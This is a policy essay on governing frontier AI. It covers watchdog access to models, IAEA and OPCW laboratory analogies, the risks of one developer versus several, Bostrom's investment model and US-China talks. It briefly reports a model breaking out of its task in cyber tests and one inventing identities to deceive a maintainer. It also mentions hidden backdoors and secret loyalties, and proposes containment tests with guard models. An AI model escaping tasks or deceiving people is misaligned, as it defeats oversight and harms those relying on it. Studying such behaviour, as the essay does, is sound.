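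The EU has had similar trouble, although it has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later under the directive that cut off foreign users. The EU can set conditions for models sold in its market, but this power does little to help it obtain a model that the US government will not let out of the country.

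A watchdog with its own frontier model would have had the same problem, because it would still have needed to test Anthropic's model. However skilled its testers are, a watchdog needs a right of access that the developer's home government has also accepted.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors use laboratories

The IAEA has research laboratories but makes neither reactors nor bombs. Its inspectors take samples of nuclear material to check a state's accounts, and wipe surfaces with cotton to pick up traces of undeclared work. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), some samples go to its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and others go to a network of 26 laboratories belonging to the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

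The agency needs the network partly because its own laboratory, at Seibersdorf, is too small. An older paper, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, reported that Seibersdorf could handle no more than a fifth of the environmental samples. The IAEA anonymises these samples before sending them out, and regularly compares the laboratories' results to check their quality.

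The agency also develops verification tools. Inspectors can now use a partly autonomous robot to check spent fuel under water, which exposes them to less radiation. With help from member states, the agency is working out how to inspect floating reactors and molten salt reactors while designers can still change the plans. An AI watchdog could likewise work out how to inspect data centres before they are built, since they are much easier to monitor if the builders leave room for the equipment.

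The IAEA relies on outside experts for knowledge it cannot get from samples. It has to estimate how long a state would need to produce material for a weapon. Experts from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, and from the European Commission helped it define a model of a secret nuclear plant, with standard processing times. Its inspectors concentrate on routes to a weapon that a state could complete quickly, especially those that take two years or less. An AI watchdog could ask developers for similar help in estimating how long a company with a given number of chips would need to train a forbidden model.

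The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning these weapons, relies even more on laboratories run by others. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. It normally has to take a test every year.

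The OPCW enforces this. It had temporarily suspended four laboratories, which appear to be one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones with a C or D in their last three tests. A suspended laboratory may not analyse real samples from inspections. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation also keeps secret which laboratories work on which case and binds them all to confidentiality.

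Many of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, including those of China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States. These governments therefore have their own experts in the system and don't all have to trust a single government. An AI watchdog could accredit national institutes in the same way. It could give each one a model in which a developer had hidden several dangerous flaws, and suspend any institute that missed too many.

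The chemical comparison is slightly less favourable than it looks. One of the Russian laboratories belongs to the institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents in Soviet times, so some of the network's expertise comes from people who once made the weapons. The treaty also lets states make small quantities of banned chemicals for protective research. An AI watchdog might likewise need to train small models with deliberate flaws, but that would fall far short of building a frontier model.

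AI models are also harder to sample than chemicals or nuclear material. AISI usually has to test a model on terms that its owner sets, whereas an inspector can carry a vial away. A laboratory can hide where a swipe came from, but experienced testers may well recognise a model from its answers. A test of hacking ability may be too easy within a year, while a test for sarin will still work in ten.

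### Research that rivals can share

An international watchdog would probably need Chinese and American scientists to work together, and governments fear that such work would help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in four areas of research would advance AI in general, help one rival more than another, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

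| Area | What rivals would work on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm claims about models, data and chips | A partner could plant a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Common procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident | States may push for rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software | A partner could misuse or tamper with them |
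| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Methods may improve a rival's models or reveal military secrets |

Verification is easier to share because it usually confirms what a developer has already declared. Two governments can develop a way to prove that a model was trained on a particular set of data without learning anything new about how to train one. American and Soviet scientists worked together on verifying nuclear tests during the Cold War. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much detail the other would see.

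Inspectors could still learn secrets in a data centre, and a partner might sabotage a tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Few militaries would like this, but neither side would trust tools it could not examine.

Evaluations cause more trouble because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learned a trick like this during a joint test could use it to improve its own models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

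This is a problem for a watchdog, because the most dangerous abilities are the ones it most needs to test. A network like the OPCW's could offer a way round it. National institutes could keep their most sensitive tests private, while the watchdog graded the institutes and compared their verdicts. The institutes could also share the software that runs the tests without sharing the questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has already used AISI's software, Inspect, and a Singaporean equivalent in a joint exercise.

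Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning about each area, and no rival governments have tested them. The judgements also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so an area where cooperation is easy may not be the most useful one. Common definitions of an incident, for example, would leak nothing but would prevent few disasters by themselves.

### Do only the builders understand frontier models?

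Developers have advantages over outside testers. They know which data and rewards shaped a model, so they can look for the cause of unwanted behaviour that an outsider can only observe. They have also spent months learning how to get good results from the model. A tester without this skill may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when a more skilful user could get it to do so within an hour.

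The speed of change makes this worse. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart, and OpenAI launched two models on the same day as Opus 5.5. A researcher who left a developer two years ago will remember how to organise a large training run but may not know the methods behind the latest models. AISI's staff call their jobs a "tour of duty", and such temporary jobs bring in fresh knowledge but make it hard to retain.

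Building a frontier model would solve less of this problem than it seems to. Companies keep their training methods secret from one another, so a watchdog that trained its own model would learn mainly about that model. To keep that knowledge current, it would have to keep up with the leading companies. It would also need to hire more of the people it already struggles to afford. Some might accept lower pay for the chance to build a model, but they would then have a model of their own to defend.

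Government researchers have found weaknesses that developers missed, so the developers do not fully understand their models either. Developers probably have a large advantage in explaining why a model misbehaves, but AISI's record suggests that good outsiders with enough access can do well at detecting misbehavior.

Much of the remaining gap comes from secrecy, which a watchdog could reduce with a legal right to see training records and question the engineers. Companies would object that inspectors might leak the records, a serious worry that a watchdog can address with secure reading rooms and criminal penalties for leaks. These measures would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

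### What belongs inside the watchdog

The watchdog should design tests and develop verification tools in-house. If it bought all its tests from developers, it could not know what the developers had left out, and if it could not check a monitoring device, it would have to trust the device's maker. Verification is also the technical work that rivals can most easily do together, so an international staff should probably start with it and leave weapons-related tests with national institutes.

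The watchdog needs to do only part of the research on safety methods itself. Its staff must be able to repeat a developer's experiments and judge whether a safeguard works, which means training small models and attacking large ones. A joint laboratory or a university is better suited to inventing new safeguards, since a regulator might be slow to admit that its own invention did not work. Like a joint safety laboratory, the watchdog would need developers' newest models for its research, since a weak model could hardly have invented identities to deceive a software maintainer.

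The watchdog should not train frontier models unless a fair experiment shows that its testers cannot do without it. Developers could hide dangerous flaws in several frontier models and give them to two teams, one of experienced testers and one of people who had recently trained other frontier models. Both teams would have the same time, computers and access. If the builders found many more flaws, the experiment should be repeated after the testers had seen the training records and hired a few former builders. If the gap then disappeared, that would be an argument for giving the watchdog a legal right to see training records and for paying its staff better. If the gap persisted, a watchdog without its own frontier models would be certifying systems it could not understand.

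## Is one shared model safer than several?

In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, Mythos 5 broke out of its task far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The samples were small, but they suggested that the two models behaved differently. If a joint laboratory were the only developer, testers would have one frontier model and no comparable one to measure it against.

Supporters of a sole developer would accept that loss in the hope of ending the race between developers, having only one set of weights to guard, and being able to stop when something goes wrong. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note based on argument rather than data, examines these hopes for a merger of all Western AGI development. It finds the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

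### Racing, pausing and theft

A merger would end the competition between Western companies, but how much this helps depends on how harmful that competition would otherwise be. Regulators can restrain it without a merger, and teams inside a single project may still race each other. Forethought adds that rivalry also has good effects, because it leads companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

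Competition between AI companies probably does more to make models reliable in everyday use than to prevent catastrophes. Customers often can't tell how safe a model is. A lawyer soon notices when a model invents a court case, but has no reason to find out whether the model would help someone else make a weapon. A company that discovered a reliable way to control its models might also keep the method secret.

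The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips should give the project a larger lead, which it could use to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the project. Politicians who founded the project to beat China would also find it awkward to announce a pause.

The security argument is stronger. Suppose a spy agency had a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of five equally advanced companies, and the five attempts were independent. The agency would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A single project would be as exposed only if the agency had that same chance of stealing its weights.

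A single project would also have more money for security and more help from the government, but it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought concedes that an international project would be even harder to guard because more governments would take part. A merger would probably do more to keep weights away from criminals and small states than from China, which would have the skill to steal them and a stronger motive to do so.

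Governments could instead impose strict security on all five companies, though a thief would still only need to breach the least secure one. But if there were a sole developer, a thief who robbed it would have the best model in the world, and nobody else outside the project would have a comparable one to use in defence.

### Shared flaws and concentrated power

If hospitals, banks and ministries in thirty countries all relied on one model, a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day. A trick that got past its safeguards in one country would probably work in the others. With several models, a hospital could use a second one to check an alarming answer, and switch if the first proved unreliable.

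Several models may still make the same mistakes, because developers use similar data and copy each other's methods. A joint laboratory could train two or three models in different ways. This would restore some variety, but the same managers would choose all the methods and could overlook the same danger in each.

Forethought worries more about concentration of power. If a single project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the US government. Someone inside might secretly train the model to be loyal to one person, and would be less likely to get caught.

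Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes what it calls a speculative scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The first project to build superintelligence might then be able to raise its own army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. It could choose to hand back some of this power, but others might be unable to force it to.

The project's founders could limit its power by publishing its risk assessments, forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and letting other firms sell versions of its model. These are sensible rules, but a powerful project might later ignore them or have them repealed. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep serving its customers whether or not it has agreed to such rules.

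Forethought's 2026 proposal for a joint project, by contrast, tentatively favours a monopoly that no single country controls. But in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says he has become more hesitant about this. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make models behave as intended. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

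*AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant project, but it concedes that having many developers may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

### A worked example

As an illustration, not an estimate of the real risks, suppose that five projects each have a 2% chance of causing a global disaster, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single project.

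A monopoly also creates a chance, q, that whoever controls it will abuse its power. Suppose this would be just as bad as the accident. The world then avoids both with probability 0.98 × (1 − q). This equals the five projects' chance of avoiding an accident, 0.98⁵, when 1 − q = 0.98⁴, which makes q about 7.8%. If q is higher, the five projects are safer.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

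| Assumption | Disaster risk with five projects | Disaster risk with one project | Added risk of abuse that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 9.6% | 2% | 7.8% |
| About half of each project's risk has a common cause | 5.9% | 2% | 4.0% |
| All the risk has a common cause | 2% | 2% | None |
| The single project is twice as careful | 9.6% | 1% | 8.7% |
| The single project is less careful | 9.6% | 5% | 4.9% |
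| Racing raises each rival's risk to 3% | 14.1% | 2% | 12.4% |
| The other projects contain four failures in five | 2.0% | 2% | About none |

The second and third rows cover correlated risks. If all five projects used a training method with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together, so merging them would prevent fewer disasters than if their failures were independent.

A monopoly might be more careful because it would have more time, or less careful because nobody would be checking its work. In this example, leaving aside any abuse of power, its risk of causing a disaster could rise almost fivefold before it matched the combined risk of the five rivals.

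The last row concerns what happens after a failure. The 9.6% figure applies only if one dangerous model is enough to ruin the world, whatever the other four can do. If well-behaved models could help people contain a dangerous one four times out of five, each project's effective risk would fall to 0.4%, and the advantage of merging would disappear. That rate may be too optimistic, because attackers often have an easier job than defenders, and a warning from another company's AI would be of little use once a new pathogen was spreading.

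The calculation also depends on the number of dangerous attempts, which may differ from the number of organisations. A sole developer that trained five models one after another, each with an independent 2% risk, would also face a combined risk of 9.6%. A monopoly reduces the danger only if it makes fewer risky attempts or learns enough between them to make the next one safer, so the ability to pause helps only if the project uses it.

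### How long would the lead last?

A monopoly can pause for as long as nobody else is close to catching up. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is one indicator of how long that is.

Recent measurements put that distance at a few months. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so its figures do not show the narrowing that AISI found in hacking.

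*How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's figure of four months gives eight. A lead of four to eight months would still leave time for only one or two of the pauses Forethought has in mind.

These figures describe a market where anyone can train a frontier model, so they are a poor guide to a monopoly protected by a ban. Open developers can now learn from published research and closed models' answers. A secretive project would give them less to learn from, and a watchdog might stop their largest training runs. Without a ban, the project's nearest rivals would be other closed developers, who could be closer behind than the open ones.

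Falling costs would shorten a lead bought with money. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a rival with a constant budget could afford a training run three times larger than its present one in a little under a year, and ten times larger in two years. Forethought suggested buying advantages of these sizes, which could therefore lose their effect within about two years, although the rate may be out of date. A legal limit on computation would last longer, because a rival would need better algorithms to get round it, not just cheaper chips.

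A monopoly might last months without enforcement. Good enforcement might extend it to years, but the project would then depend on the watchdog for most of its safety advantage.

### Who gets to use the model?

Giving many people access to the full model would also give it to people who want to break into computers or make pathogens. If the laboratory gave most people only a weakened version, a few people would keep much of the benefit and power. This would defeat the purpose for countries that joined to get the technology.

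A monopoly would tend to restrict access to its model because it wouldn't lose customers to competitors. Companies with competitors have a strong incentive to sell better products to more people at lower prices, and Forethought thinks that without this pressure the rest of the world would have much less access to powerful AI. One remedy is to let many companies adapt the shared model and compete to sell it. Prices would fall and speakers of more languages might get decent service, but the laboratory would still decide which capabilities the companies could sell.

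Open models limit how strict the laboratory can be. A ministry that finds the shared model too restricted can download an open one, adapt it and run it on its own computers. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from open models, so refusing access to a dangerous capability may delay its spread by only a few months. The laboratory could ask governments to ban open models, but then anyone it refused to serve would have no alternative.

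The laboratory could partly solve this problem by giving its best hacking model first to the people who maintain important software, so that they could repair weaknesses before others found them. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time for such work. Even a temporary monopoly could give them more time. This approach would help less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program.

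### Whose values and laws would it follow?

Somebody also has to decide what the model will refuse to do and whose instructions it will follow. For its joint project, Forethought suggests a rule that the model must not be loyal to any single country or person.

That is a good rule, but it leaves most disagreements open. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for instance, while the US Constitution generally protects it, and both countries would be founders. The laboratory could handle this by giving the model different settings in each country. It would be harder to decide whether the model should help one member's police identify protesters whose protest would be legal in another. Two governments in a trade dispute might also ask the same model for advice, and each would want to be sure it was not favouring the other.

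Forethought would leave these choices mainly to democracies, which it expects to reflect and compromise more than authoritarian states. It admits that its plan underrepresents most of the world's people. Indonesia has more people than any of the nine founders except the United States, but under the plan's formula it would start with only about 0.2% of the shares. Broader membership would be fairer but would make it harder to agree on the model's values.

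A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, now make the choice, so having several models does not make it democratic either. But users can switch models, and researchers can ask them all the same political question and see which answer differs from the rest. A bias in the only frontier model would be harder to notice, because people might come to see its answers as neutral.

### Bostrom's open global investment

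The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes that companies build advanced AI and sell shares to investors around the world, so that many countries can share in it without a joint public laboratory. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several, so his proposal is an alternative to joint public ownership more than to a single model.

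In the single-company version, a firm he calls AGI Corp would be listed on a stock exchange. All shares would carry a right to profits, but some would have one vote and others ten or a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy those with more votes. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could each invest up to a limit, such as 20%. The US government could help the company get ahead by subsidising it, waiving antitrust law and making it harder for competitors to get chips.

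Bostrom relies on property rights because courts and investors already understand them. Influential people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation, and a foreign government with a stake might be less desperate to win a race or sabotage the leader. American law gives this approach some support, since Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, whereas the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. The company could also make seizure harder by putting data centres in several countries and designing them to shut down unless enough governments kept sending a coded approval.

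Bostrom also argues that share ownership would be fairer than a purely American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks.

The comparison is a much weaker argument against a joint project. Forethought's nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's people. If their citizens had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the same formula would give about 0.91, no worse than the stock market. Real stakes would not be equal in either case.

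Bostrom's other arguments against a "CERN for AGI" are better. Governments would have to find huge sums and negotiate a new kind of organisation, which might still work more slowly than a company. Espionage would be hard to prevent among staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. A joint laboratory also would not stop others from building AI. Even Intelsat had a rival, Intersputnik, which the Soviet Union and its allies set up. A monopoly would need a binding agreement among all the capable states, and Bostrom suggests that states willing to sign one might also accept a leading company in which they could invest.

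That last step is doubtful because closing Chinese projects in favour of an American company would look like surrender, whereas a Chinese leader could present a laboratory that China helped to govern as a partnership. Bostrom acknowledges that states might be more willing to give way to a joint project, that a project run by governments may seem more legitimate, and that the host country would collect most of the tax on the company's profits.

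Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the objections to the model into three groups:

- It won't work, because governments may not keep their promises to investors. China restricts foreign investment, and even the United States might not be believed. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that foreigners still buy American bonds.
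- It won't do enough about rogue AI or misuse, and it does not lead towards a pause. Bostrom replies that governments can add rules against the first two, but agrees that a pause would need a different plan.
- It rewards the wrong people. The software engineer Wei Dai objects that founders and early investors would make fortunes from companies that, in his view, had increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom would allow higher taxes on such fortunes, short of confiscation, and thinks moral blame is a better response than punishing people afterwards for following the existing rules.

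The second reply could undermine one of Bostrom's reasons for recommending his model, which is that AI companies would accept it more readily than nationalisation. A reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plan would lose this advantage if governments added expensive policies that the companies disliked. Rules that made the model safer might therefore make it less attractive to the companies whose support it needs.

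Algon's comparison table rates the single-company version "low" for concentration of power, against "high" for a CERN for AGI. The low rating is hard to accept, because the company would have official help against its competitors and a few shareholders might hold a thousand votes per share. Bostrom would reply that the company and the host government could each stop a dangerous project. But they could also agree to continue it, and foreign owners of ordinary shares could do little about that.

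Owning shares in AGI Corp also doesn't guarantee access to its model. Even if a European pension fund owned a tenth of the company, European hospitals could lose the model overnight under a directive like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. Bostrom expects that the United States may restrict sales for military reasons, and that rivals may therefore continue their own projects. His governance model shares the profits fairly well, but it would give little protection to a country that mainly wants a reliable supply of AI.

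### What could decide between one model and several?

On present evidence, several regulated developers seem slightly safer than one, mainly because governments could more easily reverse that choice if it proved wrong. They can merge five projects later, but might be unable to break up a monopoly that controls the most capable AI. This argument fails if AI improves too fast for governments to arrange a merger, which is the situation Forethought's joint project is meant for.

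It would be especially useful to test containment by putting a model with a hidden, dangerous flaw into a closed simulated network and asking a model from another developer to detect and stop it. Researchers could then repeat the test with a guard from the flawed model's own developer. If the outside guard did much better, keeping several developers would provide protection. If both guards usually failed, one bad model would be enough for a disaster, and reducing the number of risky attempts would matter more.

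A watchdog could use company records to estimate how much harm competition does. It could compare the weeks after a rival's release with quieter times, looking at how long each developer tested its models and how often managers released a model over their testers' objections. A large difference would strengthen the case for a merger, unless regulation eliminated the difference.

The risk of abuse is much harder to measure, yet a difference of a few percentage points in that risk changes the result of the worked example. Governments could at least test the safeguards on a small joint project before giving it anything dangerous. They could have the smaller members order a shutdown that the host country opposed, and see whether the machines there stopped.

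## Would states join, who would pay, and what would come first?

A host country that let allies switch off its machines, even in a trial, would have to accept some outside control over its AI. The United States, the most likely host, opposes much weaker forms of outside control. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the India AI Impact Summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

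Trump sounded more flexible after the summit. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The two remarks are compatible if Trump mainly objects to a global body and would consider a bargain with China. He would then be unlikely to support a new UN agency, but might accept rules agreed between two governments.

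### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China have started to talk, but they have agreed on very little. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*; "super intelligence" is the White House's preferred name for AI).

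Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release. This is close to the first step in Belfield's plan for an international agency. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government seems to have announced a result by 1 December, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

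Bessent did announce one result from Shenzhen, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and both still have to decide which operations count as major.

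The talks are also vulnerable to trade disputes. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). By the start of December the US had tightened its curbs on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and Beijing had called this "economic coercion" (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

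China officially wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said so on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement that created it in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)).

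The official account of the agreement in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. It doesn't mention inspections or a joint model. For now, WAICO resembles an IAEA that helps countries use nuclear technology but doesn't send inspectors.

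The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, which is open to every country, have no power over any developer. The EU does have such power in its own market, and its technology chief's remarks about rogue AI suggest that some of its leaders see no need for a new body to protect Europeans.

### Why the leading states might refuse

A watchdog would give the United States and China reliable information about each other's largest training runs, which neither can easily get alone. That would let each be more careful. It would also help both to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller rivals. The main drawback would be a loss of secrecy, because an inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models or what its military customers do with them. The effect on either country's lead would depend on the rules. Common safety tests would slow both countries a little,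 whereas a ban on larger models would stop the race with one of them ahead.

The United States, as the leader, would give up much more in a joint laboratory. China would gain access to American methods and perhaps American chips, and the US would lose roughly what China gained. The US already has the money and the scientists, so its main benefit would be Chinese restraint. A laboratory limited to safety research would require both countries to give up less, but it would also give them less reason to stop competing.

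A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. There is a 10% chance that racing ends in a disaster, which leaves both sides with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and its rival 30%. The expected value of racing is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 for the leader and 27 for the rival.

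An agreement reduces the risk of disaster to 2% and lets the leader and the rival divide the 100. The leader is better off with any share above about 64, and the rival with any share above about 28, so a split of 68 to 32 would benefit both. An equal split would leave the leader worse off. This is a reason to expect more interest in a watchdog that preserves the lead than in a laboratory that shares everything.

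The bargain also disappears if both governments are too confident. If the leader believes it has an 80% chance and the rival believes it has 40%, they will demand about 73 and 37, which is more than there is to divide.

Something like this may be happening. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was "obviously" ahead and had to stay ahead. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) described Chinese commentators who thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Shared testing might help by giving both governments the same evidence about who is ahead. But it could hurt if it convinced the leader that the rival was too far behind for a deal to be necessary.

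Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" to mean AI. A government that believes this will give up very little of its lead unless it also believes that the winner might lose control of the AI it builds.

### Allies with money, chips and no frontier

American allies have less to lose, since most have no frontier developer and inspectors would find few secrets about training in their data centres. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have secrets to protect in their chip industries, which an agreement on chip exports would also affect. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would have to refuse customers in any country that the watchdog found in breach.

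In return, a watchdog could give allies a right to examine the models they depend on. Britain learned in 2026 how quickly it could lose access that depended on goodwill. But Britain might not want an equal arrangement if its institute can test American models early and most countries cannot, because an international right of access would end that advantage.

A joint laboratory would offer allies a supply of AI that they helped to control. An American-led laboratory would offer them better models but less control than one without the Americans, which would also cost each member more. Allies have no lead in AI to give up in either case, but they would have to commit scarce researchers who might otherwise start companies at home. Founding a laboratory without the Americans might also annoy Washington, which could see it as a rival project.

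Some allies already disagree with Washington about how to use their leverage. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in rules for military AI. The Dutch minister also said that his country should decide its own export controls, and opposed an American bill to tighten them. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, attributed the Dutch interest to European states not wanting others to settle the governance of AI without them.

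This makes allies natural founders of a watchdog, but they can agree about safety and still disagree about chips. Belfield's chip agreement depends on suppliers acting together and on buyers wanting the chips. According to TechRadar, Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, have fallen as China tries to build its own supply. If that continues, an embargo will be a weaker threat to China.

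### States without frontier developers

The largest group of states has no frontier AI developer and hardly any influence over the states that do. A dangerous model released in California or Hangzhou could harm Kenya or Peru, so a watchdog would offer these states protection and a say in decisions about acceptable risk that others now make. Inspection would reveal almost none of their secrets because they would have little to inspect.

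The drawback would come later, because a limit on training that leaves today's leaders ahead could prevent everyone else from ever catching up. Countries that resent the NPT's division of the world may be reluctant to accept another one for a technology with far more civilian uses.

A laboratory would offer them benefits sooner, such as models in their own languages, training for engineers and cheap computing. They would not lose a lead by joining, and most would pay only a small share of the budget. But they would become dependent on the laboratory, and some would have to hand over valuable health or language data. Iran's request for affordable models at the first WAICO summit suggests what many members want. A watchdog that offers only inspections would struggle to compete with WAICO for these members.

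However, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan need not choose. They could belong to both WAICO and an agency that the Americans tolerated, just as countries belong to several development banks. If two blocs each set up a body with its own safety standards, competition for members might improve the aid they offer, but it would weaken the standards, because a country that failed one body's inspection could join the other.

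Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are unusual in having both enough money to help found a laboratory and data centres large enough to need inspecting. A watchdog could offer them a secure supply of chips, which would probably do more to persuade them to join than a seat on a committee.

### What each budget would buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026 (about €630 billion at $1.15 to the euro), according to a Financial Times count. CERN's annual budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs.

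| | Money per year | Time the four companies would take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, all sources, 2026 | €0.76 billion | 11 hours |
| CERN | About €1.4 billion | 19 hours |
| Proposed European laboratory | €10–12 billion | About a week |
| The four companies, planned for 2026 | About €630 billion | A year |

The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, since some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and on data centres for ordinary customers. It also compares investment with budgets that mostly pay for salaries and running costs. But even a tenth of the companies' figure would be several times the European laboratory's budget.

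Chips give a better idea of what a laboratory could do. The Centre for Future Generations' figures from early 2025 imply that each leading chip costs about €80,000 to buy and connect. Suppose a laboratory spends half its money on chips at this price and uses them all for a single 100-day training run. Suppose also that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for an H100. Newer chips would do several times more.

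With a budget the size of the IAEA's, the laboratory could buy nearly 5,000 chips a year, which would be plenty for a watchdog. Employing 500 technical experts at €250,000 each, including overheads, might cost €125 million a year, leaving hundreds of millions for computing, secure buildings and travel. The experts could test other people's models, train small ones with deliberate flaws and develop monitoring equipment, but they could not build a frontier model.

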